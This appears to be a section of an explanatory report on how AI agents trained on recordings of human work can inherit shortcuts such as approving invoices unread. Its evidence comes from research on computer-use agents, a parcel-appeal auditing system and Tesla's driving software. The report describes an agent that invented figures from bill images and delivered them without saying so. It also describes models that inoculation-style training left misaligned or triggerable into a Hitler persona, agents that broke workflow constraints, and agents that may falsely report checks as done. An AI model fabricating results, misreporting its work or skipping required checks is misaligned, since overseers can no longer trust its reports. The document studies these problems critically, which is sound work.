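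A second paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the fault before training, the better it tends to protect. Anthropic cautions that this relationship is noisy, which makes it hard to choose a good instruction in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the protection.

In Tan's experiments, the models kept the narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction. This may be because the instruction described general malice and not the fault itself. An invoice agent trained the same way might be honest in other work and still approve invoices without reading them.

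A simpler experiment suggests how to target the habit. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Tested without any instruction, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French, again without any instruction.

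A developer could try the same with the invoice log by adding "Approve this invoice without opening the order" to the 700 traces with skipped checks and nothing to the other 300. Without the instruction, the agent might then follow the example of the 300. Keeping the 700 traces instead of deleting them could also let the agent learn other things from them, such as which account to use. The method would need testing before anyone relied on it, because choosing a language is much simpler than deciding when to check an order.

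The label can also trigger the behavior later. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned when given harmless ones, such as an instruction to be direct and honest. In another experiment, they used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training models on data that would otherwise have taught them to identify as Hitler. Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler, but some did when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Similarly, an instruction never to approve an invoice unread could conceivably bring back that habit.

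Training a model on its own answers reduced this problem in one test. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself, paired with an instruction to give them. When they later gave the model the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Traces of human work aren't written by the model being trained, so a company can't get this benefit by training on them directly.

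The developer also has to know which traces to label. If a clerk opened the order without reading it, the trace would probably go into the training data unlabelled, as an example of a proper check.

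## Agents trained on recorded computer work

Computer-use agents work from screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. Their developers often have a language model mark the steps in each recording that training should ignore. This filtering can improve the agents a lot. But developers designed these filters to find wrong clicks and wasted steps, and a skipped check doesn't look like either.

### From a recording to a policy

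Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the recording tool, data, code and models from *OpenCUA*, so outsiders can follow a recording through to a trained agent. Students, annotation companies and online crowdworkers recorded 22,625 tasks on their own computers, for less than $1 per task. They chose tasks involving about 200 popular applications and websites, and could edit a recording before submitting it. Reviewers graded the tasks for clear goals, variety and complexity.

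A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events. The software compresses these by fixed rules, merging key presses into text and reducing each mouse movement to its start and end. It then pairs each action with a screenshot taken just beforehand. For a click, it uses a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because otherwise the pointer might already be on the right button and reveal where to click. After compression, the average task has 18.6 steps.

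In this format, a clerk who opened a purchase order for two seconds looks the same as one who read it for four minutes, because the screenshots and clicks are identical. The compression removes the timing that could have helped an analyst find orders that clerks approved without reading.

The team first trained a model directly on about 27,000 recordings, including some it didn't release. The model succeeded at 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in which a script checks each result.

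The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add written reasoning to the recordings. For each step, Claude compared the screenshots before and after the action and judged whether the action was correct and necessary. If it wasn't, Claude noted why, and the researchers did not train the model on that step. Claude also wrote reasoning to precede each action, using its notes on earlier steps, so the reasoning could mention a previous mistake and how to fix it. With this reasoning and some other changes, such as adding general text to the training data, a model trained on about the same number of recordings reached 18.5%.

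If this method were applied to the invoice log, Claude would have to write a reason for each invoice the clerk approved without reading. The clerk may have wanted to clear the queue before lunch, but the recording doesn't show that. Claude might instead write that the amount looks normal for this supplier, and the agent would learn both the shortcut and a plausible excuse for it.

### Error marking and added reasoning

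OpenCUA's ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, don't show how much of its improvement came from ignoring bad steps, because none of them removed only the error marking. One used an earlier system's simpler reasoning, and success fell from 15.3% to 11.5%, but that change removed both the error marking and the more detailed reasoning. Another changed only the mix of reasoning formats in the training data, and success fell from 18.5% to 13.1%, so the form of the reasoning matters a lot by itself.

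*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) evaluated whole attempts and individual steps separately, using recordings of an AI agent. OpenAI's computer-use model attempted each of 1,326 web tasks 16 times, and GPT-4o judged 13,338 of those attempts successful. Another model, o4-mini, then scored every step in the successful attempts from 0 to 10, based on whether the step helped with the task and whether any of three alternatives would have been better. Fewer than half the steps in these successful attempts counted as correct.

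The researchers trained one model on every step of the successful attempts and another only on the correct steps. The second model still saw the bad steps as part of the history, so it could learn to recover from them, but it wasn't trained to produce them. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, training only on the correct steps raised success from 29.9% to 39.6%, even though it cut the training data from 97,000 steps to 46,000. On two other sets of web tasks, the gains ranged from 2 to 9 percentage points.

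Adding reasoning to the filtered steps lowered the success rate on a single attempt by between 1.5 and 6 points in five of six comparisons, but in all six it raised the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed. He et al. consider the second measure a better guide to reliability. The single-attempt rate seems more relevant to invoices, though, because a company needs to pay each one correctly the first time.

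*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of filtering. A program checked whether each attempt had reached the goal, and a model then marked redundant steps in the successful ones so that training would ignore them. This stage of training raised one model's OSWorld score by 3.1 points and another's by 3.7. The researchers didn't test the step filter separately, so some of that gain may have come from the extra successful examples. They report that without strict filtering, models became fragile and sometimes clicked the same spot endlessly.

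Throwing away every failed attempt also wastes information. Xue and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones, found the first step where they diverged, and trained the model to prefer the successful action. This added another 3.2 and 3.0 points. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the correct steps from failed attempts. A company could do the same with a trace that ended in a wrong payment, since the clerk may still have chosen the right account.

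OpenCUA's largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, and EvoCUA's best reached 56.7% in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in EvoCUA's comparison, at 62.9%. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the best agents now probably score much higher.

### What carries over to recordings of people

The WebSTAR and EvoCUA results come from machine-made attempts, and OpenCUA's largest model also trained on 8,000 of these. Keeping bad steps in the history without training the agent to produce them should work equally well on human recordings, though the gains may differ because people make different mistakes.

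Bu and colleagues compared the mistakes of 12 agents with those in OpenCUA's human recordings. The people mostly made simple mistakes in carrying out an action, which were visible at once. The agents more often planned badly or misjudged their progress, and some of their mistakes became visible only several steps later. Such mistakes are hard to recover from. An OpenCUA model that took over a task immediately after a mistake finished it 45.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when it took over five steps later. Clerks' recordings could teach an agent to undo a misplaced click, but might contain few examples of the mistakes the agent will make.

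Success is also harder to judge in an office. Researchers can run the same web task 16 times and check the results, but a clerk handles each invoice once, and the company may never find out whether the payment was right. A clerk's recording, unlike a machine's, also omits some actions, such as a phone call to the purchasing department, so a model grading the recorded steps could mark a well-founded approval as a mistake.

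People recorded OpenCUA's demonstrations specifically for a dataset. They had no employer's approval procedure to follow and no queue of invoices to clear, so they had little reason to take the kind of shortcut a clerk would. OpenCUA shows that developers can build a working agent from human recordings, but it provides little evidence about what the agent learns from shortcuts in them.

### Written skills from traces

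Developers can write instructions from traces and store them as a skill, a file that an agent opens when it seems relevant. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the value of such skills depends on outcome labels. Despite the title, the traces came from AI agents' attempts at benchmark tasks, not from live business systems or human workers.

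The experiments used two benchmarks. In ThinkingBox-Bench, agents handle support requests for businesses such as a bank and a hotel, and pass only if the final records match the expected ones. In APEX-Agents, agents produce work such as financial analyses and legal memos. GPT-5.4 did the tasks and wrote the skills. For the main comparison, it received three successful and two failed attempts at each of up to ten tasks, with or without labels showing which had succeeded.

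Agents given skills written without labels scored 3.1 points lower on ThinkingBox-Bench (95% interval 1.4 to 4.7) than agents given skills written with labels. On APEX-Agents they scored 0.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The 3.1-point loss is large compared with the benefit of having a skill at all. Agents without skills passed 48.9% of attempts on ThinkingBox-Bench. Step-by-step skills raised that rate by 3.8 points when written with labels and by 1.0 point when written without them, and the smaller gain could also be chance.

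The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also changed the instructions for writing the skills. Even in the unlabelled version, they used past results to choose tasks that the agent passed only some of the time. In a test closer to a real company's situation, they chose tasks at random and provided no labels. None of the resulting skills clearly helped in any of the five business areas of ThinkingBox-Bench, though some did in law and management consulting on APEX-Agents.

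Failures can be useful examples too. On ThinkingBox-Bench, skills written from labelled successes and failures beat those written from successes alone by 2.4 points, although the two sets of examples came from different tasks. In the invoice log, suppose 4% of the invoices are wrong and the clerk catches every wrong one when they open the order. The 700 unread approvals then include 28 wrong payments, and the other 972 traces count as successes. The clerk skipped the check in 69% of those successes, so a model looking for common habits in them would recommend skipping it. If the model also had the 28 failures, it could find that the clerk hadn't opened the order in any of them. This only works if the company has discovered the wrong payments.

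When there were no labels, the model's instructions for one type of skill were to describe "recurring observable structure", and the most common structure in the clerk's log is the shortcut.

One car insurance skill required a signed form because the model had generalised from a case in another state. Agents using this skill failed all five attempts at a valid request. A manager could have fixed this by deleting the line that required the form, but adding a check to a skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out. For every type of skill tested, most failed attempts came after the agent had opened the skill meant for that task.

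### Copying a human procedure

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 human workers, hired through a freelancing site, with four AI agents on 16 office tasks. They recorded everyone's actions and had a language model turn the recordings into lists of steps. The agents were much faster, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower.

In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images reliably, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying that it had. The researchers then gave it the steps a person had followed, which were to view the bills one at a time, extract the data from each and combine the results. With these steps, the agent completed the task correctly.

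Giving the agent a human procedure didn't help with a data analysis task in which it got stuck navigating the files. The researchers think the agent already had the procedure but couldn't carry it out. When a person found the files for it, the agent finished the analysis correctly. These are single examples using agents from 2025, so they show only that copying people can help when an agent lacks a good method.

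In the bill task, a human example led the agent to do the work properly, which is encouraging for companies that want to learn from their employees' recordings. But the agent had invented the numbers before it saw any human example, so deleting every shortcut from a log wouldn't guarantee an honest agent. The researchers suggest that training may encourage fabrication by rewarding agents for producing any output, though they didn't test this.

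If an invoice agent writes "checked against purchase order" without opening the order, it may have learned this from the clerks' log. To check, a company should also test a copy of the model that hasn't trained on the log. If both copies make false reports equally often, the log is probably not the cause.

The lists of steps could also hide the fabrication. In the bill task, the relevant step described a script that extracted data from receipts, although the agent had made up the entries. A skill based on such a list could repeat the false description.

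### Why a finished shortcut passes the filters

When the clerk approves an invoice without reading it, the recording passes the usual tests for training data. The invoice is approved, as requested, and clicking "approve" is the most direct way to advance the task. Even if the company knew which payments were wrong, a filter that kept every successful trace would keep 672 of the 700 traces with skipped checks.

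A filter that judges individual steps could be worse, because it might remove the checks. In WebSTAR, o4-mini lowers a step's score if another action would be more effective. In the researchers' example, when the answer is already on the screen, reporting it is better than scrolling. By similar reasoning, opening a purchase order might get a lower score when the "approve" button is already on the screen. OpenCUA and EvoCUA also exclude steps that a model labels redundant.

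Suppose clerks open the order for 300 of 1,000 invoices, and a filter removes that step as redundant whenever the order matches the invoice. If 4% of invoices are wrong, the filter removes 288 of the 300 examples of opening the order, leaving 12 alongside the 700 examples of skipping it. A policy that reproduces those proportions opens the order 1.7% of the time, compared with the clerks' 30%. Nobody appears to have tested this on workplace logs, but a filter could easily classify people's checks as redundant. In the comparison of people and agents, skilled workers often opened a file just to confirm that it was right, and reread their instructions partway through.

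A more complete task description could help. If the goal is "approve the invoice after checking it against the purchase order", a clerk who skips the check hasn't completed the task. But the description has to come from the company's procedure. OpenCUA has a model rewrite vague goals more precisely. If the model bases the new goal on what the clerk did, it might write only "approve the invoice", and an approval without the check would count as completing the task.

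The filter needs to examine the actions as well as the result. *Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines verification to cover the task's constraints, the sequence of actions and the final state of the files and records. The sequence of actions is essential for the invoice check because opening a purchase order doesn't change it, so an approval made after reading the order carefully can leave the same payment record as one made without reading it.

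### Scoring compliance as well as completion

Some benchmarks penalise a skipped step if that step should have left a record. In one ThinkingBox-Bench task, the agent had to open a ticket, request an approval and mark the request as pending. Agents using one type of skill often stopped after opening the ticket and passed 4 of 15 attempts.

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company using ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to manage operations such as support requests and equipment. Agents had to complete 50 tasks without breaking stated constraints. For example, employees might not be allowed to hold equipment that requires a higher security clearance than theirs. The researchers scored task completion and compliance with the constraints separately.

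Violations were hard to avoid because the system made further changes automatically. For example, giving someone a fourth piece of equipment could lower their clearance, so they were no longer allowed to keep equipment they already had. Agents normally saw only the direct response to each action, such as a message that the assignment had succeeded. In a second version, they also saw a log of every change to the database.

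| Model | Completed | Completed without a violation | Completed, with change log | Completed without a violation, with change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

These results are weak evidence about imitating human shortcuts, since the agents weren't trained on clerks' work and mostly failed to foresee side effects. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the results do show that a filter that checks only for completion can let violations through. Without the change log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 50 tasks and broke a constraint in 14 of those 16. A developer who kept every completed attempt as training data would train the next agent mostly on violations.

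The change log helped every model, so an invoice agent might also follow rules better if it could see the consequences of its approvals. Even with the log, the models broke rules in around half or more of the tasks they completed.

Benchmarks like this seem uncommon. Gupta and colleagues compared theirs with eight earlier ones and found that only one, ST-WebAgentBench, tested whether agents followed constraints. Their scores depend on the final state of the database, so they would not reflect a skipped check that did no harm.

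A company could test its invoice agent better by preparing 100 invoices, four of which don't match their purchase orders, and recording whether the agent opens each order before approving the invoice. An agent that approves every invoice without opening its purchase order would handle 96% correctly but never follow the procedure. Conformance checking, which compares a log with the prescribed steps, could automatically count the orders the agent didn't open.

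The company should run the test several times, because small differences can change what an agent does. One OpenCUA model, set to always choose its most likely action, solved about 20% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt but 39% at least once in 16 attempts. The tasks differed between attempts only in minor details, such as the date on the computer.

The four mismatched invoices would also show whether the agent uses the orders it opens. If it opens all 100 orders and still approves those four invoices, it has probably learned to open orders without comparing them with the invoices.

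## Deployed systems that learned from people who cut corners

A company that prepares 100 test invoices knows the right answer to each one, but once an agent handles real cases, the decisions of the staff it learned from are often the only answers available for comparison. A Chinese logistics carrier evaluated its agent against such decisions, and the agent scored only slightly higher than a program that approves everything.

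### Turning two auditors' work into rules

In *Trace2Policy* (2026), Zha, Wang and colleagues at the delivery company SF Express describe an agent that decides appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels. For each appeal, an auditor reads the parcel's file, approves or rejects the appeal and assigns it a category.

Software recorded two expert auditors' clicks, typing and browser activity, with a small screenshot around each click. It used parcel numbers to split the recording into cases, which produced 555 traces. A model that reads images turned 476 of these traces into written records of what the auditor had looked at, what they had decided and their apparent reasoning. A language model then wrote 62 rules from these records.

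The first version of the rules hardly helped. Five language models that followed it agreed with the auditors' decisions 69.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% for the same models without rules. The team then improved the rules over eight rounds, each with 10 to 20 new cases:

1. Apply the rules to the cases and compare the results with the auditors' decisions.
2. Sort the errors by whether a rule was missing, a rule was wrong or two rules conflicted.
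3. Group errors that have the same cause and write one fix for each group.
4. Check that the fixes don't spoil cases that the rules previously got right.

At first, this work took about 70 hours of experts' time. In a later version, language models did it for $5 to $10.

The refined rules raised average agreement to 78.9% on the cases the team had used to refine them. On 40 other cases, though, they scored 75.1%, slightly below the first version's 76.4%. They still gave the right category much more often, 52.2% of the time compared with 36.4%.

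Written rules can also make a capable model worse. On a separate set of 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the auditors 82.7% of the time without rules and 74.1% with the first version of the rules. The weaker Kimi K2.5 improved from 50.4% to 73.2%. The researchers think strong models follow explicit rules even when their own reasoning is better. Similarly, an invoice agent that would otherwise open the purchase order might skip that step if given the rule "For regular suppliers, approve without opening the order."

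### Conventions that nobody had written down

The refinement uncovered three conventions that the auditors knew but no manual described. The first concerned liability codes. The auditors' software displayed only the current code, which a reviewer might have just changed. The team had added a rule in round three to reject an appeal if a certain shared-liability code appeared. In round five, agreement fell to 70%, with six errors in 20 cases, partly because that code could be a result of the review rather than a reason to reject. The team changed the rules to rely on the words reviewers used to describe their actions, and agreement returned to 90% in the next round.

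The auditors also knew that "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment meant the reviewer was reassigning liability, which amounted to approving the appeal. They knew too that headquarters could act on an appeal without granting what the person asked for.

An invoice log could contain similar conventions, such as an abbreviation that means "I phoned the supplier". An agent that doesn't know the abbreviation might learn that clerks approve such invoices without checking them. Refinement like this could therefore help separate some harmless workarounds from harmful shortcuts.

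However, the conventions about codes and "C:" mainly help an agent read what a reviewer has already decided. Learning them can make the agent agree with the records more often without making it better at judging whether an appeal is valid.

### Barely better than approving everything

For the live system, the team turned the rules into an ordinary 1,193-line program that decides cases without a language model. Over 22 days, a person kept adding and correcting rules.

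Zha and colleagues describe this as a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases, but that number is the total of three test sets, two of which date from just before the 22 days began. They also list as a limitation that they had validated the system online with only five parcels. The results therefore come mostly from testing on past decisions.

| | Main benchmark | Held-out cases | Recent week |
|---|---|---|---|
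| Number of cases | 993 | 1,462 | 894 |
| Agreement if a program approves everything | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Agreement of the deployed program | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Share of auditors' rejections it also rejected | 39% | 29% | 34% |
| Share of its rejections that auditors shared | 69% | 53% | 59% |
| Rejection F1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

F1 combines the two percentages above it into a score from 0 to 1. Approving every appeal gives an F1 of 0, because no appeal is ever rejected.

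The held-out cases are the fairest test, because the team developed the rules on the main benchmark and used the recent week to write some of them later. Auditors rejected about 342 of the 1,462 held-out appeals. Going by the published rates, the program rejected about 99 of these and missed the other 243. It also rejected about 88 appeals that the auditors had approved. It agreed with the auditors on only about ten more cases than a program that approves everything would, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

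Still, the deployed program did better than the system it replaced, which used a language model for every case. That older system agreed with the auditors 72.7% of the time on the main benchmark, less often than if it had approved every case.

Overall agreement can also hide a large improvement. On the separate set of 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 with the refined rules caught 90% of the auditors' rejections, compared with 28% for the deployed program. But Claude also rejected many appeals that the auditors had approved, so its overall agreement was 77.2%, almost the same as the 77.0% from approving every appeal.

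The program lacks a useful rule, which would reject an appeal if an earlier audit had settled the point and the person appealing offered no new evidence. The rule was left out because it would have raised agreement on the main benchmark by less than the team's threshold of 2 percentage points. On the 139 cases, it would have raised agreement by about 6 points. A company that keeps only the rules that noticeably raise agreement could discard an important check because it seldom changes the decision.

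### How agreement can reward a habit

If its other rules don't settle a case, the program approves the appeal and records the same reason each time. The team tried sending these cases, 13% to 20% of the total, to Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Agreement with the auditors fell by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points because the model rejected too many appeals that the auditors had approved.

Zha and colleagues conclude that the model didn't take into account that auditors approve about three quarters of appeals. They may be right, but the result would look the same if auditors approved doubtful appeals out of habit and the model correctly rejected some of them. The paper doesn't report whether the auditors took shortcuts, and its agreement figures don't show which explanation is correct.

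Suppose auditors approve 750 of 1,000 appeals, but 50 of those approvals are wrong because nobody read the file. An agent that decides every appeal correctly agrees with the auditors 95% of the time, while an agent that copies the 50 wrong approvals agrees 100% of the time. The refinement loop would make the first agent worse by treating its correct rejections of those 50 appeals as errors and changing the rules until it approved them.

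Rejection scores are more informative than overall agreement when most decisions are approvals, but they have the same weakness because they treat the auditors' rejections as the right answers. The team attributed about 40% of the refined rules' remaining errors to cases where the right answer was unclear.

A random audit of approved appeals, like the one suggested for skipped invoices, would reveal more. According to a comment in the program's code, staff can reconsider a rejection but can't reverse an approval, so a wrong rejection is more likely to be discovered. The comment's advice is to reject too many appeals rather than too few. Yet the program missed more than 60% of the auditors' rejections in every test set.

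### Auditors who see the advice first

In the live system, auditors still reviewed every case, and the team treated their decisions as correct when evaluating and improving the program. But the auditors saw the program's recommendation before they decided, and people tend to be drawn towards a suggestion they have already seen, an effect called anchoring.

Suppose an auditor working alone would agree with the program in 75% of cases. If the auditor accepts its advice without thinking in a fifth of the other 25%, agreement rises to 80%. That 5-point increase is as large as the program's biggest advantage over approving everything, although the program hasn't improved.

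Zha and colleagues consider this the most important warning for anyone who evaluates a deployed system this way, and say it may have inflated their results by an unknown amount. The two earlier test sets predate the 22 days, so any advice those auditors saw presumably came from an earlier system. They recommend a separate study in which auditors decide without seeing the program's answer. That would remove the anchoring, but not the habit of approving without reading.

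Anchoring also affects what the program learns next. The team plans to update the rules once at least five similar errors accumulate, and an error counts only if an auditor disagrees with the program. As in Meta's planned loop, the program would not learn from mistakes that reviewers approve without reading.

The team also suggests that high-confidence cases could gradually skip human review. On the 139 cases, the program reported high confidence in 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones, so its confidence ratings are of very little use for identifying which cases are safe to leave unreviewed. The team itself advises against using these ratings to decide which cases to pass to a language model.

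### Tesla's programmed rolling stop

Cars offer a much larger example of software that learned from people who break rules. A driver who rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction saves a few seconds and usually does no harm, much like the clerk who skips the purchase order. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. FSD rolled through stop signs before it learned from human driving.

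Tesla added a "rolling stop" function in October 2020. It described the function to the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could pass through a junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping if it met seven conditions:

- The driver had enabled the function.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
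- The car was already travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was good enough.
- No road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to disable the function through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

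Engineers designed this shortcut, perhaps because people drive that way. The car didn't learn it from recordings, so it was easy to find and remove. A list of conditions also showed when the car would take the shortcut, whereas a trained policy has no such list to inspect.

### A network trained on selected drivers

For years, Tesla's engineers wrote rules for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, such as stopping at a red light. The company then began training a neural network to choose the car's path by imitating human drivers. The blogger Greenspun quotes passages about this change from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*. By early 2023, the network had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. It didn't work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips.

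A Tesla engineer, Dhaval Shroff, told Isaacson that the network would drive better than the average driver because Tesla used only examples in which people had handled a situation well. Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched the clips and graded them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

This standard probably excludes crashes and sudden braking. It may not exclude rolling stops, since passengers award the stars, and a passenger in a hurry may not mind a slow roll through an empty junction. If the graders felt the same way, rolling stops would be about as common in the selected clips as in the full set. If most of the selected drivers rolled through, a network that favours the most common action would roll through even more often than they did. Filters for computer recordings can similarly miss skipped checks.

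Some rule-breaking was part of the appeal of imitation. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* reports that imitation let the car avoid obstacles even if it had to break some rules. In a demonstration, the car got past bins, debris and fallen traffic cones. This resembles a workaround that serves a rule's purpose, such as crossing a lane marking to avoid hitting something. According to the same article, US officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping at stop signs.

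The network took over city driving in 2024 and motorway driving at the end of that September, according to Fortune (2025).

Workers continued to label good and bad driving, including the system's own. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former labellers, and five said clips regularly showed FSD speeding. Engineers and managers treated this as a low priority. One labeller had seen a car travelling at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters didn't see the videos, and Tesla didn't respond to its questions.

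Four former employees said Tesla often started work on a fault after it appeared in the news or on social media. For example, reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings led to a project on crossings. A fault that outsiders rarely complain about could therefore go unfixed for years. Speeding might be one such fault, since many drivers speed themselves.

### The investigation of traffic violations

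In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. By December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) listed 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 from the media, some of which may describe the same incident. The complaints and reports described cars that ran red lights, entered the wrong side of the road or went straight from a turn-only lane.

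Tesla's answers to the agency's questions were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA repeatedly gave it more time for some of them. NHTSA (2026) moved one deadline to 13 April because Tesla said it had so much data to review. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a further extension on 20 March. The investigation was still active in late May, when Reuters published its article, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result since. (It did upgrade a separate investigation, into how FSD handles poor visibility, to the next stage.)

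In October 2026, NHTSA also began considering a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the petition, which includes links to three videos. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant it.

### What could make a car break a rule

A car that runs a red light may have learned to do so from people, or it may have failed to detect the light. NHTSA's questions to Tesla could help separate these explanations. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing which signals and signs the system detected, whether it identified them correctly and what it planned to do. The car hadn't taken a shortcut if the system misidentified a red light as green, but imitation would be a more plausible cause if it identified the red light correctly and planned to drive on.

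The network may have learned to speed from people, but engineers might also have caused the behaviour more directly. One labeller told Reuters that cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a "Mad Max" mode for more aggressive driving.

Some of the faults are older than the network. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or exceed speed limits (Fortune, 2023). NHTSA is now investigating the turn-only lane fault again. Imitation can't be the only cause of that fault, since it occurred before the network replaced the old rules, but the rules and the network could have produced it for different reasons.

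Reports of individual crashes rarely give enough detail to show where the car's behaviour came from. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man in New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. The headline doesn't specify whether this was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for motorways. The crash shows only that a car under driver assistance can run a stop sign.

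To tell whether the network reproduces, filters or amplifies drivers' violations, researchers would need to compare how often it and human drivers commit them at the same kinds of junctions. Tesla publishes crash comparisons instead, and these haven't always been fair. It once claimed that cars using its driver assistance travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. But for its own cars it had counted only crashes in which airbags inflated, while the national figure included every crash in which a vehicle needed towing. When a researcher working for Reuters counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the ratio fell to about three. That still didn't allow for Teslas being newer than the average car or for FSD being used mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Even a fair crash rate wouldn't measure how often the cars roll through stop signs.

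Tesla could test the role of imitation by training a second version of the network without the clips of rolling stops, then comparing how often the two versions roll through the same simulated junctions.
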